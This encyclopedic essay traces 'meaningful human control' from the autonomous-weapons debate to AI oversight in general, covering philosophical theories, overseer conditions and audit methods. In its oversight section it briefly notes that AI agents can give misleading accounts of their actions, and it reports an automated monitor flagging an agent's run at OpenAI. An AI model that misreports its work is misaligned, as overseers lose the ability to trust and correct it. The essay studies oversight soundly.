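# Meaningful human control as a general principle for overseeing AI systems

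## How the phrase moved from weapons to AI in general

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have real influence over the consequential behaviour of an automated system and bear responsibility for it. A person's presence in the process is not enough. Campaigners introduced the phrase in 2013, in the debate about autonomous weapons. Since then engineers, philosophers and regulators have applied it, or something close to it, to self-driving cars, medical software, automated decisions about loans and benefits, and AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, with little human direction between steps).

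### The 2013 proposal

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), signed by AI researchers, gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people make all the targeting decisions for those.

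The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a UK organisation that works for legal limits on weapons. A defence minister had just assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without reference to any human authority, would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be entirely legal, provided the controlling system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law.

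The two positions are compatible if "human control" requires very little. Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, and that this alone could not be sufficient. It asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over each individual attack. The operator would need adequate information about the target area, why the system had proposed a particular object as a target, and the likely effects. A person would have to start the attack through a positive action, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the outcome.

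Sensor-fused munitions, which already existed, help explain the insistence on individual attacks. Article 36 described them later that year in a memorandum for diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013). A commander chooses an area, and the munition searches it and strikes the first object that fits a programmed profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. A tractor or a school bus might fit the profile too, so the commander's control depends on keeping the area small enough and the time short enough to know what else is there. If the same munition could roam for days, the commander would make the same initial decision but have far less control over the result.

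### What each word adds

The US Department of Defense had used the expression "human control" in a 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, before the longer phrase "meaningful human control" appeared in 2013. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains what the longer phrase added. "Control" is more precise than a human "in the loop" and more active than "judgment", the preferred word in American policy. "Human" implicitly assigns responsibility for each attack to people. "Meaningful" concerns the quality of the control, and most of the later argument has been about this word.

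In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, then analysts at a Washington think tank, used an imagined case to show what "meaningful" excludes. A person in a room has to press a button every time a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires the weapon but knows nothing about the target or the consequences, so the control is "far from meaningful".

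They compare this with a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft too distant to see. The pilot also relies entirely on sensors and computers, may have only seconds to decide, and leaves it to a computer to guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as meaningful control, because the pilot combines the readings with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation to judge whether the shot is lawful and appropriate. The person with the button lacks meaningful control because they act by reflex and without the information needed to make that judgment, rather than because they rely on machines or act quickly.

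### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop watches and can intervene. When people are out of the loop, or "off" it, the system acts without human approval or supervision, and people contribute only through its earlier design and programming.

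"Meaningful human control" can mean different things to different speakers. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof imagines three states that all endorse the principle. The first requires informed human approval of every action, the second requires a human veto, and the third requires nothing beyond the original programming. The second arrangement is already common. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft faster than a person could approve each shot. People decide the rules of engagement, switch the system on, and supervise it so that they can switch it off.

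These labels describe a person's place in the process but not whether the person makes any difference. Control is *formal* when someone has an assigned role, such as approving a decision, whether or not they can affect the outcome. It is *substantive* when the outcome would change if the responsible person had good reason to change it.

A bank clerk may have to sign every loan refusal that a computer proposes. If the clerk sees only a score, has a minute for each case, and risks a reprimand for departing from the score, the control is formal, because signing changes hardly any outcomes. It becomes substantive if the clerk has the applicant's file, time to telephone about a gap in the salary record, and the authority to grant the loan. The clerk is in the loop in both cases. A supervisor on the loop, who approves nothing but can spot a run of strange refusals and halt the system, may well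 have more real control than a clerk who sees only the score.

Crootof calls someone in the first clerk's position a "human rubber stamp" and adds that such a person is likely to become the legal and moral scapegoat.

### From weapons talks to the EU AI Act

In May 2014, governments first discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Meaningful human control became a major theme at the meeting. Crootof dates the first influential use of the phrase to a briefing Article 36 wrote for it, rather than to the 2013 paper.

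AI researchers took up the phrase next, though still to discuss weapons. An open letter, which its organisers announced at an AI conference on 28 July 2015, called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported a day later that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed it.

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by the political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, loosened the phrase's tie to weapons by starting with technology in general and only then turning to the use of force. Roff and Moyes argued that people control a technology better under four conditions, none of them specific to war: the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent; the user has accurate information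 about the aim, the tool and the setting; someone can act and intervene in time; and someone is accountable.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, explicitly extended the phrase beyond weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* opens with an armed drone that kills civilians by mistake and a fatal 2016 crash in which a car in autonomous mode misidentified a large white truck as part of the sky. They asked of both cases how to avoid unreasonable risks and whom to hold responsible when no one was steering. They answered that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and facts (tracking), and that the outcome must be traceable to at least one suitable person (tracing). They meant these conditions to guide the designers of civilian systems, such as self-driving cars, as much as the makers of weapons.

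European data protection authorities arrived at a similar idea in 2018. EU law had, in some form, restricted decisions made about a person by a machine alone since the 1990s. An organisation might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the computer produced. Under the authorities' guidance, token involvement does not count, and the reviewer needs both the authority and the competence to change the decision. This is almost exactly the bank clerk's case. The guidance was probably shaped more by the history of data protection than by anything diplomats had discussed in Geneva.

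In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission put "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) endorsed the non-binding list. It also said that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs. The EU AI Act of 2024 legally requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them.

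The European texts mostly use the term "oversight", while the weapons debate uses "control". The difference matters because one can oversee a process without being able to alter it. Perhaps for that reason, the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), included "active involvement" in its definition of human oversight of automated decisions.

By 2025 meaningful human control had become a general principle for AI in the academic literature. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) apply it to medical diagnosis, driving and court decisions. Their introduction credits the concept to the Delft philosophers, although a later section correctly traces the term to Article 36.

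### Why it spread, and what it left open

The phrase "meaningful human control" does not mention weapons or depend on a definition of autonomy. Avoiding a definition was useful in Geneva, where diplomats could not agree on which weapons were autonomous and any technical definition risked going out of date. UNIDIR's researchers saw an advantage in a phrase that people could use without technical knowledge or a forecast of where the technology was going. Applying it means asking what the person overseeing a system can know and do, and that question works equally well for a missile battery and a program that sorts job applications.

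The phrase was also very hard to oppose. Article 36 observed in its memorandum that no state was likely to argue for releasing weapons with no human control at all. Supporters of a ban could read the phrase as a ban, while governments with automated defences could read it as a description of what they already did. Roff and Moyes acknowledged that "meaningful" mainly marked the concept as one that still needed a collective definition. Crootof partly defends this approach, noting that states often agree first on something broad, such as a right to life, and argue later about what it implies for capital punishment.

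The agreement was never complete. The United States has resisted the phrase for fear that it would invite scrutiny of existing weapons and slow down new ones, according to *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, an article from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares. It has instead proposed terms such as "appropriate care", which are no clearer.

The first question left open by those who accepted the phrase was what people are supposed to control. Article 36 had called for control over individual attacks. Others soon dropped those words, and UNIDIR's researchers noted that control could then apply to the whole weapon or only to how it selects and attacks targets. Civilian uses add to the ambiguity. Control over a self-driving car could mean control over a single manoeuvre, the journey, or the software that runs in every car of that model.

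It was also unclear how much control was enough. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of calling off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the catapult, whose stones could not be called back once launched. A standard that ancient weapons also fail does little to identify what is new about autonomous ones. But Horowitz and Scharre were just as worried that without any standard, the phrase would become an "empty platitude" that appears to settle the problem.

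The European Parliament's 2018 resolution defines lethal autonomous weapons as those "without meaningful human control" over selecting and attacking individual targets. This definition is circular, because whether a weapon is autonomous then depends on a term that nobody has defined. The European Student Think Tank's *Towards Comprehensive Regulation* (2025) still had to use it because the EU had no newer one. The phrase began as a complaint about control that amounts to pushing a button, but Project Ploughshares reports that Roff later objected that many people now took it to mean physical control, so that an older and more harmful weapon could seem preferable just because a human pushes the button.

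### Three purposes

Part of the difficulty is that people want meaningful human control for different reasons. One is safety, since a person may notice that a system has misread the situation and stop it before the harm spreads. Horowitz and Scharre call this controllability, and they particularly fear a malfunctioning weapon that attacks many wrong targets.

Another is **responsibility**. If an autonomous weapon malfunctions and strikes the wrong target, none of the people who designed, tested and deployed it chose that target. This may create a responsibility gap, which is a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible because nobody had enough control or knowledge. Deciding in advance who will take the blame does not close the gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and that blaming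 someone who lacked them is unfair and hard to sustain in court.

The last is **respect for the people affected**. Some hold that it is wrong to let a machine decide whether a person lives or dies, however good the machine becomes. Article 36's original paper makes a related point about law. The law requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. No formula fixes the balance, and the paper treats the weighing as a moral act that people should perform. The corresponding claim in civilian life is that someone who loses a benefit or a job should be able to put their case to a person.

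*What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) uses much the same concerns (lawful protection during attacks, accountability and human dignity) to distinguish meaningful control from perfunctory control.

A measure that serves one purpose of human control may not serve the others. Suppose a program reads medical scans better than any doctor, and doctors who overrule it make the results worse on average. Safety is then a reason against giving doctors a veto. Responsibility might be satisfied by a doctor who answers for the result, or perhaps by a manufacturer who accepts liability, while a patient could still reasonably want a human to make the decision. Or suppose engineers add a second program that shuts down the first at any sign of malfunction. That might improve safety a great deal and do nothing for responsibility or respect. Evidence about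 how many machine errors people catch therefore bears directly on the safety argument for human control, but much less directly on the arguments from responsibility and respect.

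## The main philosophical theory: tracking human reasons and tracing responsibility

The best-known theory of meaningful human control starts from responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft, asked what control people need over an autonomous system before anyone can fairly hold them responsible for what it does. Philosophers of free will had long asked the same question about human actions, and the two adapted one of their answers to machines.

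### How a responsibility gap opens

A responsibility gap can open even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the programmers of an autonomous weapon know exactly what it cannot do, but do not feel responsible for its use because they expect commanders to make the important decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. If it then kills the wrong people, no one involved both understood its limits and felt responsible for its use.

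Putting a person in the loop does not solve this, as the case of the person with the button and the light bulb showed. Even someone whose action makes a real difference to the outcome may lack the understanding to act well, or the psychological capacity to do so under pressure. So the theory has to define control as more than the power to cause something.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no side in the general debate about free will, but they borrow a compatibilist theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, provided the right kind of process produced them. Such a process might run partly through a machine, which is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the theory. On a rival view, people are responsible only if they have a special power to act outside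 the ordinary chain of causes. If that were true, passing a decision to a machine would seem to remove responsibility for it, since machines have no such power.

Fischer and Ravizza call the control needed for responsibility *guidance control*. A person has it over an action when the process that led to the action meets two requirements.

The process must be moderately **reasons-responsive**. In a broad enough range of situations, a person acting through it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and know that they ought to go out, but be unable to. Their phobia keeps the reason from having any effect, so they lack guidance control. The other situations serve only to test the process actually at work, so the person does not need to be able to bring them about.

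The process must also be **the person's own**. They must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for it, and they must have good evidence for both beliefs. Anyone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of their own way of deciding and cannot blame it for the result. A victim of brainwashing, by contrast, may respond to reasons very well, but the process that makes them do so belongs to somebody else.

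Fischer and Ravizza had in mind a process inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to include operators, software, sensors and interfaces, arguing that people now act through all of these. In their version, reasons-responsiveness becomes the tracking condition and ownership becomes the tracing condition.

### Tracking: the right answer for the right reason

The theory uses Robert Nozick's account of knowledge to define "responsive" precisely. Philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief, until some found counterexamples. Nozick was one of many who then tried to repair the definition.

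A viewer watching a Wimbledon final goes to make coffee when Federer is about to beat Nadal. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final between the same players, which Federer won. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is justified, but it is true only by luck.

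Under Nozick's account, a person S knows a proposition P when:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe it.
4. If P were true, S would believe it.

The viewer fails the third condition, because they would have believed that Federer won even if he had lost after the rain. The last two conditions are counterfactual, meaning they concern what would happen if things were different. A belief that meets them tracks the truth, as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature of a room.

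The same test works for a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies but learned to detect snow instead. It still got new pictures right, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background and the husky photographs did not.

To track wolves, the classifier must label a wolf as a wolf, and it does. It must also still do so if the background changes, but it would presumably label a wolf on grass as a husky. Finally, it must not label anything else as a wolf, whatever the background, but it would label a husky in the snow as one. The classifier fails these counterfactual tests even if it has never made a mistake. More photographs of the same kind would not expose the fault, since snow would still go with wolves in almost all of them. Somebody has to break that link on purpose, for instance by showing the classifier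 a husky in the snow.

The theory does not rule out statistical systems just because they always make some errors. It requires them to meet a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, but does not specify the threshold.

Tracking requires a system to be *demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances*, and to the facts that bear on them, however many layers of software and machinery lie between people and the outcome. If a commander wants to spare children, a weapon that misidentifies children as soldiers fails to track the facts, while a weapon that detects children perfectly but attacks them anyway has the facts right and fails to track the commander's reasons.

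### Tracing: someone who understood and accepted responsibility

A drunk driver who causes a crash may have been unable to control the car at that moment. People still hold the driver responsible because the driver, while still sober, chose to drink knowing that a drive home would follow. Responsibility traces back from the crash to that earlier choice. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

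Responsibility is harder to trace for autonomous systems because many people contribute to them. Airliners, for example, have systems that steer them away from collisions, and pilots normally defer to these in an emergency. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will allow them to do what they ought to do. A pilot who neglects this and then finds that the system blocks the right manoeuvre may be responsible for the accident. But since no pilot can inspect everything, responsibility may also trace back to an engineer or mechanic who failed to do their part. Designers also have a duty to build systems that users can reasonably check.

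The tracing condition therefore requires at least one person, somewhere in the design or use of the system, who:

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person must meet both requirements, and no single programmer or commander in the earlier case does. This is hard to achieve in practice because a general would have to know the weapon's range and accuracy, whether it could operate lawfully in that location, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off in time. An official procedure that requires the general to consider all this does not provide the understanding needed to do so.

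### Two surprising results

Under this theory, a system can be under meaningful human control even if it has no operator and nobody can intervene, provided it tracks the relevant reasons and its behaviour traces back to a suitable person. Those reasons may be a designer's or a legislator's instead of the user's. People can also improve tracking by changing a system's surroundings instead of the system itself. For example, a vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control on a road closed to cyclists.

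Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree with campaigners who insist that a person must start each individual attack. But they do not conclude that autonomous weapons are acceptable now. In 2018 they thought such weapons could not reliably tell which civilians had taken up arms, and so would fail the tracking condition on an ordinary battlefield. Better technology and tighter limits on use could in principle fix this.

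A system can also be under meaningful human control while it serves bad ends. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The attack is a crime, and the commander clearly committed it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that both the tracking and tracing conditions hold, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander understands both the weapon and their own responsibility. On the two philosophers' view, meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable.

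### Four properties that engineers can design for

Engineers would find an instruction to make software respond to moral reasons hard to apply. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to turn the theory into properties that designers could work towards. One of their two examples is a hiring system. Applicants record video answers to set questions, and software scores traits such as creativity from their facial expressions, words and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, and neither the employer nor the applicants receive an explanation of the scores.

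**An explicit moral domain.** Makers of self-driving cars already specify the roads and conditions in which a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also have designers specify what a system ought and ought not to do, and build in limits that keep it within that domain. For the hiring system, this means deciding, for example, how to balance applicants' interest in choosing how they present themselves against the employer's wish to reduce discrimination. The researchers concede that the moral boundaries will stay blurred, so people must be able to judge when to depart from them, or whether to use the system at all.

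People and software need **compatible representations** of the task and of each other's limits. A car becomes dangerous if the driver thinks the car is in control while its software is designed to rely on the driver. In hiring, the employer and the applicants may mean different things by "teamwork", and the software may measure something different again.

Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability, which includes time and tools as well as skill. A manager who has the final say over hiring but only signs off on the software's list has authority without the ability to use it well.

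**Human decisions should be linked to the system's actions.** Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. Afterwards, others should be able to trace an outcome back to the decisions that led to it, which requires records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition.

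They consider all four properties necessary for meaningful human control, but not sufficient. Each property comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The list came from structured brainstorming among engineers, philosophers, computer scientists and designers, so the claim that the properties are necessary rests on the participants' judgement, not on a comparison of systems with and without them.

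Others have nonetheless applied the list. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) measures control in partially automated cars by combining drivers' behaviour with their questionnaire answers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the rule about ability and authority to AI agents that write software. It argues that an organisation preserves the gap by design if it makes someone responsible for an agent but leaves operational control with somebody else. The paper also states that no strong evidence supports the practice it recommends.

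### Whose reasons count?

The word "reason" in the tracking condition is ambiguous. A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to act, while a normative reason is a fact that actually counts in favour of acting. People who carry an umbrella because they wrongly expect rain have a motivating reason but no normative one. A designer who wants a system to track motivating reasons should study what its users want, but tracking normative reasons requires working out what the users ought to do, which may be different.

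The theory's origins favour reading "reasons" as normative reasons. People with an irresistible addiction act on motivating reasons, since they want the drug and believe that taking it will satisfy them. But they lack guidance control because they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) also adopts the normative reading.

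On this reading, the weapon used in the unlawful attack seems to fail the tracking condition after all, even though nobody doubts who is to blame. The commander had an excellent reason not to attack, and the weapon could not respond to it.

It also creates a problem about responsibility. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone. The danger to a child in the road then gives the car's passenger, its designer and the legislator who permitted it the same reason to want the car to brake. We therefore cannot tell which of them is responsible from the fact that the car tracks this reason. Defenders of the theory could reject such moral theories, but that is a large commitment to make for the sake of a design guideline. They could return to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, and give up the support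 of Fischer and Ravizza. Or they could use tracing to settle who is responsible and tracking only to ensure that the system responds to the right considerations. The last option seems to give up the least, since tracing already has to identify a particular person.

Baum and colleagues propose a different reply based on roles. They imagine the head of a research group who has an AI agent manage her correspondence. She has a reason to keep unpublished work confidential as a member of her institution, and a reason to make time for students as their supervisor. Both may ultimately rest on considerations that apply to everyone, but they reach the agent through her roles, so the reasons it tracks are hers. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits the theory to cases where somebody occupies such a role. The reply works well for one person and her assistant, but it seems to leave much of the problem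 unsolved for a car, whose designers, owners and regulators all have roles that give them reasons to prevent the same crash.

Their example also shows that a system can respond to immediate reasons and miss more distant ones. The agent might have a sound reason to decline each meeting, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. Over a week, however, most of the refusals might fall on students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The supervisor would reject that pattern, though no single refusal reveals it. Baum and colleagues suggest that she write down in advance her purposes, limits and commitments, and when the agent must consult her, then revise them after inspecting what it did. They illustrate this philosophical proposal with an imagined case instead of a trial.

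### Does the term have too many meanings?

Another objection is that "meaningful human control" is too ambiguous to guide anyone. "Meaningful" could describe the control, the person who exercises it (such as a radiologist, if the system reads X-rays), or the parts of life that people should keep for themselves. The human could be a designer, an operator, a government or a person affected by the system. A pedestrian who cannot tell whether a driverless car has noticed them has lost some control over their safety, and giving the passenger a better brake would not restore it. The object of control could be the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the decision to use AI at all. Liu and Xu report that the term still has no universally accepted definition. They regard it as closer to a philosophy of control than to a specific theory that people can act on.

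Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that their theory picks out one meaning and states conditions for it. But the conditions are also ambiguous, because someone must decide which reasons are relevant, whose reasons they are and how much responsiveness is enough. They acknowledge this. A self-driving car should follow traffic law and some unwritten conventions of the road, but unlike a care robot, it need not respond to the norms of nursing. Two people can therefore accept the whole theory and still disagree about whether a particular car meets its conditions, because they disagree about what cars should do.

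This limits what the theory can settle, but the theory can still be useful. It requires designers to state whose reasons they have in mind, and it is easy to adapt to different fields. For example, *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) applies modified versions of the tracking and tracing conditions to scientists who rely on machine learning, and treats their control as a matter of degree.

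### Safety or responsibility?

Safety, responsibility and respect for the people affected can each require human involvement at a different point. This theory was built around responsibility. It allows control without an operator, so it cannot satisfy someone who thinks that only a human may decide to kill.

The theory's defenders say it is about safety as well as blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that tracing ensures there is always someone able and motivated to prevent harm. Baum and colleagues prefer to describe the goal as closing a *control gap*, by which they mean building systems whose risks are morally acceptable, rather than finding someone to blame. Neither of these philosophical papers tests the empirical question of whether systems that satisfy the two conditions cause less harm.

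### Is responsiveness the same as control?

The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks the tracking condition requires the wrong thing. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, gives the example of an office thermostat set to 72°F. A colleague coming to a meeting has a medical condition and may fall ill if the room is cold. This is a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat cannot respond to it. Wood then imagines a smarter thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels and cools the room when the owner wears a thick sweater. The colleague suffers because the owner forgot about them, but the thermostat was under the owner's control throughout.

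Similarly, a person who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it with gross negligence. Wood concludes that control comes from the limits people set beforehand. An anti-tank weapon that cannot distinguish tanks from bulldozers may be acceptable far from any building site, or at night when nobody is working. If its users know its weaknesses and choose the time, place and targets accordingly, they control it even though they cannot call it back.

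Part of this disagreement is only apparent. Wood asks whether the thermostat responds to reasons, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would ask whether the thermostat and its owner do so together. An owner who usually remembers such things is still reasons-responsive after one lapse. Both sides also agree that restricting where a machine operates is a way to control it. The remaining disagreement is about changes that nobody foresaw. If a family walks into the target area after launch, the tracking condition requires some part of the whole arrangement to respond. For Wood, the users have control because they made this unlikely and are answerable for the remaining risk.

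The opposite case, a machine that responds superbly to moral reasons but that nobody can redirect, is harder for the theory. If its designer understands it and accepts responsibility for it, it appears to satisfy both conditions. But if the reasons it tracks are normative, meaning facts about what people ought to do, the machine could follow them while ignoring what anyone actually decides. Many people would say such a machine was well behaved but not under control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' properties would exclude it, because they require that people be able to influence a system throughout its operation and to overrule it. They would also exclude Wood's anti-tank weapon once it is in flight, and other systems that the original theory could accept without an operator.

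## What a person needs in order to control a system, and how to test for it

An organisation that automates important decisions will usually appoint somebody to oversee them, such as a caseworker who approves each one or a technician with a stop button. The appointment alone gives that person only formal control. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what else the person needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that someone can reliably avert a harm only if:

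- some action open to them would avert it (*causal power*);
- they know that the harm is coming and which action would avert it (*epistemic access*);
- they can decide on that action and carry it out (*self-control*); and
- they want to avert it (*fitting intentions*).

On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result. Sterz and colleagues add fitting intentions because a saboteur could be fully responsible and still be a bad overseer. All four conditions come in degrees, and the paper does not specify how much of each a given job requires.

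Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, proposes three tests: controllability, authority and contestability. Tom Crick is chief scientific adviser at a British government department but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. Controllability and authority mostly concern the overseer, who must be technically able to intervene in time and have the organisation's permission to do so. Contestability concerns the person affected by the decision, who must know that AI played a part, understand enough to dispute the result, and have somewhere effective to take the dispute. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions describe only the overseer, so all four could be met even if the person affected never learned that there was anything to appeal against.

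### When a single requirement is missing

An overseer needs the power to change the outcome, independent information, time, competence, authority, and a motive to use them. A bank clerk who signs loan refusals but lacks any one of these does not have meaningful control over the decisions.

If the clerk lacks **power**, they can mark a refusal as wrong, but the software sends the refusal letter anyway. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, and a broken stop button is another example. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group could not alter how the algorithm was applied. People seem to sense when they lack power. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about a drone crash, and less causally connected to it,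 than those who had one.

A clerk without independent **information** sees only the score and the software's summary of the file. If the summary leaves out a salary, the clerk will agree with the refusal for the same bad reason the software proposed it. The problem is worse with AI agents, which can give misleading accounts of what they have done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can "independently see into the loop".

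A reviewer needs enough **time** to assess each decision. A clerk who has 300 refusals to sign in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each, which is too little if a file takes ten minutes to read. Reviewers under this kind of pressure ration their attention. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a typical case. A recruiting manager is trained to review every candidate's score, but concentrates on the candidates whom the software rated "green" and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The manager therefore has substantive control over the green applications but only formal control over the red ones.

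A clerk may also have the whole file and enough time but be unable to understand a self-employed applicant's accounts. Sterz and colleagues think **competence** matters because it makes the other conditions easier to meet, so they do not list it separately. A competent person is more likely to know what to do and to manage to do it. But competent people can still lose their self-control in the relevant sense. The paper's example is someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander.

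**Authority** differs from power because the clerk may have a working override button but a manager who forbids its use. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally change the category. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had too little time and training.

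Without a **motive**, the clerk could correct the refusal but has no reason to, or has a reason not to. The EDPS sees Australia's Robodebt scheme as an example. From 2016 to 2019, the government compared tax records with the income that welfare claimants had reported and sent out debt notices where the two differed. In theory, staff had the power and understanding to stop a wrong notice, but their targets rewarded them for the number they processed. Smaller incentives can also discourage corrections. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report after each override may hold back if they think they could not explain it well. An employer could weaken that incentive by asking reviewers for a short reason whether or not they override the system.

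### Why an override rate proves little

How often reviewers overrule a system is not enough to show whether they have real control. Suppose Ruth and Martin each review 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which the system gets 100 wrong, and each overrides 100, or 1%. Ruth overrides exactly the 100 wrong ones. Martin chooses his 100 at random, so on average he corrects one error and turns 99 correct decisions into wrong ones.

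| | Override rate | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Ruth | 1% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Martin | 1% | 1 | 99 | 198 |

Martin has nearly doubled the number of wrong decisions with the same override rate as Ruth.

How often people follow a system's recommendations doesn't show how carefully they review them. The European Data Protection Supervisor cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have examined every case carefully and found that the system was usually right, or they may have hardly looked. To find out, an auditor would need to know how often the system was wrong when the officers agreed with it, and how often the officers were right when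 they disagreed. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, because reviewers override less both when the system improves and when they get tired.

The override rate limits how many of a system's errors reviewers can have caught. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer overrides it in 1%, the reviewer has caught at most a fifth of its errors.

### Better tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check human oversight. An auditor can go through a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. This is easy to do, but an overseer could pass and still miss every error. The auditor can instead watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly.

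The simplest test is **whether overrides take effect**. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a check that a human operator can take control at any time while the system runs. If a machine has a stop button, a tester can press it and see whether the machine stops. A bank could sample last month's overrides and check whether the letters applicants eventually received match them.

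**Timing** each review also helps, mainly by exposing reviews that were too short. A reviewer who approves a forty-page file in twenty seconds has not read it, but taking an hour doesn't prove that a reviewer read it carefully. If the system keeps acting during the review, the delay before the fix matters too, and timing only the start of the review would miss it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives an example from OpenAI. An automated monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run until 2.5 hours later.

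Auditors can learn more if reviewers **record their own judgment before they see the machine's answer**. Sterz and colleagues recommend this order because people who see the answer first tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it. Auditors can also use the record to count how often reviewers abandon correct answers. Suppose a reviewer of 200 yes-or-no decisions initially disagrees with the machine in 40 of them, then sees its answers and gives way in all 40. If the machine was wrong in 15 of those cases, the reviewer abandoned 15 correct answers. Without the initial judgments, auditors would see only an override rate of zero. The method takes longer, however, and the EDPS suggests it only for tasks that are not urgent.

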